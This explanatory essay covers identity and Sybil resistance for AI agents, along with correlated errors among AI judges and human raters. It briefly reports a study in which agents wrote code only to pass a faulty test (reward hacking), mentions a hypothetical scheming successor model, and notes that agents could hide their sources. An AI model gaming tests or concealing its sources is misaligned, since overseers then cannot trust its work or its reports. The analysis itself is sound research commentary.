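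Chip makers are bringing such tools to agents. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. This may help a firm supervise its own agents, but it wouldn't help the regulator find a machine that doesn't reply.

### A registry of names

A registry can give agents lasting names without a company in charge. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed one for Ethereum in August 2025, and its contracts have been live since January 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each new agent gets the next number in a sequence. The number belongs to a wallet, a cryptographic key that can hold digital property, and the number's owner can transfer it to someone else.

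The blockchain records who owns each number, so nobody has to trust a registrar to keep the list. But the registry certifies only the number, and anyone can register as many as they like for a transaction fee. An agent can also register on several blockchains. A later version of Ethereum's *ERC 8004* acknowledges that "Sybil attacks are still possible".

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 agent registrations made on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Few led to a working agent. A valid description file that listed a service existed for 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, people registered nearly half of the agents in batches of up to 182, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of them.

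On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1% of wallets owned only 12%, but ownership may be more concentrated than it looks because one person can open thousands of wallets. More than three-quarters of the agents there with a usable description followed one of two templates. A few operators may have registered most of these agents, or many people may have used the same tool. A large owner isn't necessarily suspicious. For example, one account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The number of wallets could therefore be much higher or much lower than the number of principals.

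ERC-8004 also lets clients rate agents. The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but it identifies owners only by their wallets, so an owner can get around the rule with a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating would lift the typical agent's score above 90 out of 100. That rating would cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than a third of a cent on Base.

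The contract doesn't restrict ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, which makes it even easier to lower a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A service can prevent this by ignoring ratings outside the scale, and the standard advises services to count only reviewers they have selected. Somebody then has to decide which reviewers deserve trust, just as somebody has to choose the seeds in a trust graph.

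### Delegation from a verified person

An issuer can also certify the person behind an agent instead of the agent itself. *The Defiant's World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets holders of a World ID, a credential based on iris scans, authorise agents to act for them. The toolkit works with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services.

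AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, explains how a service makes the check, and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* sets out the rules at a search service. Suppose Ann wants her agent to search the web through Exa:

1. An Orb scans Ann's eyes. If World hasn't enrolled her before, she gets a World ID.
2. Ann's agent has a wallet. She uses her World ID to register it in AgentBook, a list that connects wallets to anonymous numbers. All the wallets she registers lead to the same number.
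3. The agent sends Exa a search request with a proof signed by the wallet's key.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Ann's number. It learns that a unique person authorised the agent, but not who she is.
5. Exa checks how many free requests that number has used this month. If it is fewer than 100, the search is free. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Ann gets 100 free searches a month no matter how many agents she runs. If Exa gave 100 to each wallet instead, she would get 5,000 by running 50 agents with a wallet each. Exa also doesn't have to decide what counts as one agent, because it counts only people.

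The limit applies only to free searches. A request with an API key, a string that identifies a customer to a service, skips the check and is billed as usual. That does little harm when only free searches are at stake, but a site that limited votes or concert tickets per person would have to apply the same limit to every other way of voting or buying.

Exa has to trust World to enrol each person only once and hope that Ann's agents are hers. She could authorise a stranger's agent for money. The buyer would need her only to register the agent, which could then keep working under her number, so delegation may make renting a credential even easier than it was on Idena. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could do lasting damage to its reputation. Ann would also give up her free searches, though many people never use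 theirs. Even someone who won't lend an ID can use it to get something for somebody else, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors, and Chan and colleagues think this would be hard to track or prevent.

The scheme also seems to protect privacy less well than a separate pseudonym for each site. If AgentBook gives every service the same number for Ann, then Exa and AgentLair could compare records and see that the same person was behind a set of searches and a set of emails, even if services never identify the human, as AgentLair says.

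### Delegation within a firm

Companies usually want to know who is using their services, but an agent now often logs in as its user, so the service can't tell which of them is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI (2025)* calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead, using OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

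The agent sends the firm's login server its own credential and a token from its user, Ann. The server returns a new token that identifies both of them separately, as *AI Identity (2026)* explains. A service that receives this token can see that Ann's agent made the request and that Ann authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents (2025)* describes a similar procedure. Ann registers the agent with her identity provider and then issues a delegation token, and the service can check both her token and the agent's.

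Agents may delegate in turn to other agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0 (2025)* proposes that no one be able to pass on more authority than they have, and recommends time limits. If Ann lets her agent spend $100 by Friday, the agent couldn't let a sub-agent spend $200. But it could let ten sub-agents spend $100 each without breaking that rule, and together they could spend $1,000. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total for Ann, as Exa does with her searches.

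These tokens show who authorised an agent, but not that the person has only one account. A firm's own server can limit each member of staff to one account. Outsiders dealing with the firm would have to count companies instead, and although a company register gives each company a unique number, one owner can form several companies.

Other businesses are developing credentials for agents. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a trial in which agents present an identity credential when they propose a payment. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) discusses similar plans at the company Indicio. Sites may soon have many kinds of certificate to choose from.

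### Why more certifiers can mean more identities

It is tempting for a site to accept all of them, because any single one excludes somebody. Suppose one owner holds the following:

| Certificate | What it represents | Number the owner holds |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | A person | 1 |
| Company registration | A company | 3 |
| Developer or cloud account | A paying customer | 6 |
| Hardware attestation | A chip | 40 |
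| ERC-8004 entry | A name | 1,000 |

If the site opens an account for anyone with any one of these, the owner can open 1,050 accounts. If the site instead demands one of each, and never accepts the same certificate twice, the owner can open only one. In general, with n₁, n₂, … certificates of each kind, the owner can get

n₁ + n₂ + … accounts if any certificate will do, and

min(n₁, n₂, …) accounts if the site requires all of them.

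A site therefore becomes more vulnerable if it accepts another certificate as an alternative, and can only become safer if it requires that certificate in addition to the others. But a site that required all five would exclude everyone without a company, which is most people. Accepting a certificate from either of two strict issuers, such as a tax office and a bank, weakens protection much less than accepting one from either a strict issuer or a registry that gives a name to anyone who pays a fee.

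### Certifiers that nobody chose

Instead of using these schemes, most services today ask for a phone number, a payment card or an API key, and rely on phone companies and banks to limit the number of identities. Douceur warned that systems with such implicit certifiers should be "acutely mindful of this reliance", because a seemingly unrelated change can remove their protection.

His example was CFS, the storage system that labelled computers partly by their internet addresses. Under the older addressing system, addresses were scarce and a household usually had one. The privacy extensions to its successor, IPv6, let a computer choose the second half of its address at random and change it regularly so that websites can't track it. That half is 64 bits long, so one connection could supply 2⁶⁴ addresses, or about 18 quintillion, and CFS could no longer have relied on addresses being scarce.

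Payment cards have the same problem. Banks check who their customers are, but some let a customer create a virtual card number for each shop, so that a thief who steals one can't use it elsewhere. A shop that offers one free trial per card may then give the same customer a dozen trials. Charging money doesn't solve this, because payments can slow abuse without showing how many people are behind it, as an article on AgentKit that MEXC republished points out.

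Phone numbers are limited mainly because each one usually requires a SIM card or a contract. If a phone company lets customers add numbers in an app, perhaps to separate work calls from private ones, identities become cheaper on every site that confirms accounts by text message. The phone company has no reason to warn those sites.

API keys are the weakest of the three. Services issue them for billing and access, and a customer may create a separate key for each project so that cancelling one doesn't interrupt the others. Only the company that issued the keys can see that they belong to one account. If the account depends on an email address and a card, the key is no better evidence of a distinct customer than the card.

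Services can still use phone numbers and cards to deter casual abuse, but an operator who relies on them should check every few months what a thousand of them cost.

### Standards at the end of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity in several sessions at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), published on 1 December, describes these discussions. They took place in the group responsible for OAuth, in the WIMSE group, which works on identities for running programs, and in AUDIT, an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents.

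OAuth and WIMSE participants have not settled which unit to identify. In a joint session, they discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, which don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that it is unclear what a service needs to know when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task. A service that knows which software sent a request still knows little about whether the software had permission to send it, and the service can often check that permission without learning who gave it.

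These standards are mainly about permission and accountability. They could help a bank establish that Ann authorised a transfer, but they wouldn't stop Ann from opening a second account under another name. Someone still has to make sure, when an account is opened, that its owner doesn't already have one.

Blockchain standards are at an early stage too. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards directly concerned with AI agents were final. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether identity frameworks for agents would be practical at scale. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as a gap.

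### Who should have the power to certify

Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar would be a poor fit for agents that people can copy and retire within seconds, on platforms that don't trust each other. In their design, which has no central registrar, an agent creates its own identifier from a public key, and further checks cover its model's fingerprint, its behaviour over time and the human who delegated authority to it.

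But one agent can have a thousand such identifiers. In Ramil and colleagues' threat model, attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. The link to a human could limit how many agents a principal runs, but people in this framework identify themselves through existing systems such as OAuth, so somebody with ten OAuth accounts could appear as ten humans. The design may make agents more accountable, but Douceur's result still applies unless some party ensures that each person has only one identity.

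Flanagan worries mainly about what identifying agents would reveal about the people behind them. An agent's instructions can contain far more than a browsing history. Someone might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits their budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but someone could assemble it if agents carried identifiers that linked them across services.

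Whoever issues IDs would also gain power over who can take part. Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that agents might deal mainly with other agents that have IDs, which would leave users little choice but to accept the drawbacks. Governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID, and services could use the data to rank people and unfairly refuse some. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. Services could limit how often agents without IDs make requests, but should still let them in.

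A certifier may also be careless. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

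People who host their own agents are the hardest to include. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service could give an ID to anyone who runs an agent at home, so nobody would need to use a big company's model to get one. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so someone who controls a thousand addresses can get a thousand certificates. An ID service that was just as easy to use would include self-hosted agents, but it would also let an attacker get as many IDs as they wanted.

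## When distinct participants are not independent

Suppose a certifier ensured that every account on a site belonged to a different person or firm. The number of accounts would then equal the number of participants, but those participants could still provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a company will default on its debts. One has read its audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different arguments, but all of them rely on one credit-rating report. If that report is wrong, all three will probably be wrong too. Checking identities doesn't distinguish the two groups, because each contains three real people.

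Participants can also share a model or an instruction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes programming tasks in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or break the rules by writing code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rules. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 44% did (30 of 68). These agents had no record of anyone else's work to imitate, so a single shared sentence led many of them to make the same wrong choice.

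### Reports that add nothing

Bara defines redundancy without mentioning identities. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports someone already has, and Z a new report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil" if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already has R. If it is zero, reading Z would not change the beliefs about Θ of a perfect reasoner who has R. This doesn't depend on who wrote Z or how original it sounds, so a stranger's long new essay can be redundant, and a second report from the same person can be informative if it contains a new measurement.

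Bara then shows that reports can't create evidence. If E is a body of evidence and Y is any set of reports drawn only from E, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

A thousand summaries of the credit-rating report can't jointly contain more information about the company than the report does. A second summary may still be useful, because it may include something the first left out.

The condition "drawn only from E" is easy to break with AI. A model that summarises a report on a real company may correct it using facts from its training data, which are a second source of evidence. Bara therefore used fictional companies in the experiments described below.

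### Copying and corroboration can look identical

Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and anyone who investigates it gets the right answer 70% of the time. Two agents both report "yes". This could have happened in two ways:

1. One agent investigated and the other copied its answer. The second report adds nothing, so the probability of "yes" is 70%.
2. Both investigated independently. The probability is then 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%.

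The reports are the same in both histories, so a rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. The safest compromise is about 77.2%, which is off by 7.2 percentage points whichever history is true. Bara's theorem is that no rule of this kind can guarantee a smaller error.

The wording of reports may give clues about copying, but these clues can mislead. Bara tested a program that groups similar reports and counts each group once. Each test had four reports, based either on one source or on four. Bara also replaced the written explanations with text that looked alike or different, without changing the estimates. The program was counting styles of writing, since changing the wording changed the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while going from one source to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable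 from zero. This was a deliberately artificial test of one method, so it doesn't show that every such filter fails this badly.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles had a near-copy in another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Their detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 versions reworded by AI models. A second test, which looks for names missing from the earlier article, recognised most of the AI rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

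Another experiment gave AI models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Telling phi4 that the reprints came from one news agency story made little difference, but the same note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero.

A record of where reports came from can therefore help, but only if somebody keeps it honestly. An agent whose reports carry more weight when they look independent has a reason to hide its sources. Bara adds that two reports can share a cause that nobody recorded, and that people can fake sources as well as identities. If someone sets up ten websites with the same false story, the record would list ten sources, so the sources need certifying just as identities do.

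### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara measured the effect of repeated reports with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their quarterly revenue. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth since the previous quarter. The memo's figures could be inaccurate, and the model could make mistakes in combining them.

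A naive method averaged the reports as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue about 95% of the time. The interval contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Adding reports kept narrowing the interval but hardly made the average more accurate.

Spreading the reports across more memos solved the problem. The naive interval contained the truth 40.0% of the time with 16 reports on one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16 reports on 16 different memos. The second rate matched that of a method that accounted for which reports shared a memo.

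That better-informed method still fell to 85% coverage in the first experiment because it assumed that the errors in separate readings of a memo were unrelated. If one reading put the revenue too high compared with the memo, other readings usually did too. Bara estimated the correlation between the model's reading errors, excluding errors in the memo itself, at 0.719. Allowing for this correlation brought coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to try this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data.

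### How many independent reports a group is worth

Let v be the variance of one report's error, which is its average squared size if the reports aren't biased. If the errors of m reports are independent, their average has variance v/m. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

(v/m) × (1 + ρ(m − 1))

An average of k independent reports has variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally precise:

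k = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ is a correlation, though Douceur uses the same symbol for a resource ratio. With ρ = 0.7, 32 reports count as 32/22.7, or about 1.4, independent reports. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, so even a million such reports would count as less than 1.43.

In Bara's experiment, the memo's own errors and the shared reading errors together imply a correlation of about 0.81 between reports. At that correlation, 32 readings of a memo were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

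The formula is exact for averages of equally precise reports with equal correlations, and only approximate for yes-or-no answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for reports that are each right 65% of the time. They also estimated how much weight AI models give to three agreeing reports from one source when the prompt states the correlation:

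| Correlation | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Formula | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The larger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were almost exactly right. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports' errors were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were pure copies. Strong models can evidently do this arithmetic when given the correlation, but finding the correlation is usually the hard part.

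### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and may use several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If nine instances of one model judge an answer and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and another 91 instances would add less than 0.1.

Giving each instance a different role may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed attempt to improve voting on competition mathematics by telling instances to use different strategies, such as working backwards.

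The same problem affects research by AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Someone who treats the papers as independent may become very confident that the successor isn't scheming, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, that mistake undermines the evidence in every paper.

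Different models also make related errors, so using a mix of them does not ensure independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

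An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company.

The 60% figure is a rate of agreement on wrong answers, not a correlation between errors, so it can't go into the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes.

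The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual abilities would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Having a certifier confirm that every judge came from a different company would do very little to ensure that their errors were independent. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated for pairs of models from the same company than for other pairs, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

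Newer models show similar correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often all members of a group are wrong at once. For example, three judges could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. Their errors could fall so that either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, in which case they never all fail together, or so that either one or all three are wrong, in which case they all fail on a quarter of the questions. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models Chen tested failed together on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that a standard calculation from the correlations predicted.

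Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret, because an unexpected outcome affects every forecaster's error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Two people who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, so such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers measure error.

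Adding judges that differ more helps more than adding copies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. Adding people may help even more. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), an experiment on spotting AI-generated legal evidence, the correlations between four models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. If all the judges are equally accurate, two models with a correlation of 0.75 count as 1.1 independent judges, while a person and a model with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.5.

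### Human raters who share conditions

People can share errors too, if they have the same training, follow the same guidelines or work the same exhausting shifts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 raters in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Each group counts as 9.6 independent raters, so all 1,000 count as about 48.

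Doubling the size of every group would raise this from 48 to only 49, because no group can be worth more than ten. Hiring 200 people into a new group with different conditions would instead raise it to 57. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for votes on AI answers.

These numbers are only an illustration because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured the correlation among the raters who train AI models. It could be far lower than 0.1 for simple tasks, or much higher if many raters secretly use the same chatbot, as some contractors have.

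The formula also leaves out biases that shift the average in one direction. Suppose stressful work makes a fifth of ratings 15 percentage points more likely to favour a comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points whether there are 50 raters or 50,000, so adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted preference.

### Why the head count still matters

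Correlated raters can still be informative. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a sample of 48 independent raters is normally enough to show that a majority prefers it, with a typical sampling error of about 7 percentage points. A sample of that size isn't enough to settle a split as close as 52 to 48.

Voting can also work well despite correlated errors if the wrong answers are scattered. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a correct answer can win without a majority, such as with 40% of the votes when no wrong answer gets more than 10%. Voting works less well when nearly all the voters who err choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5%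 for the best model alone.

A more basic reason to keep the head count is that raters aren't always there to provide evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may apply the developer's own standards to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or help decide, as representatives of the wider population, how a model should behave.

When the question is whether a medical answer is correct, 600 doctors who learned the same mistake from one textbook should count for much less than 600 independent experts. But if a developer asks how a chatbot should talk about religion, 600 people from one region each have a claim to be heard, even if they all learned their views at the same schools. Their shared view is part of what the developer wants to know, so it isn't an error to correct. Elections also count each person's vote in full, even when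 many voters read the same newspaper.

Raters can be distinct people without being representative. Coyne argues that raters can have this kind of authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer has agreed to give it to them. A vendor could supply 1,000 certified people who all live in the same two cities. A representative pool also needs an accurate head count, because a rater with three accounts gets three people's share of the decision, even if every answer is sincere.
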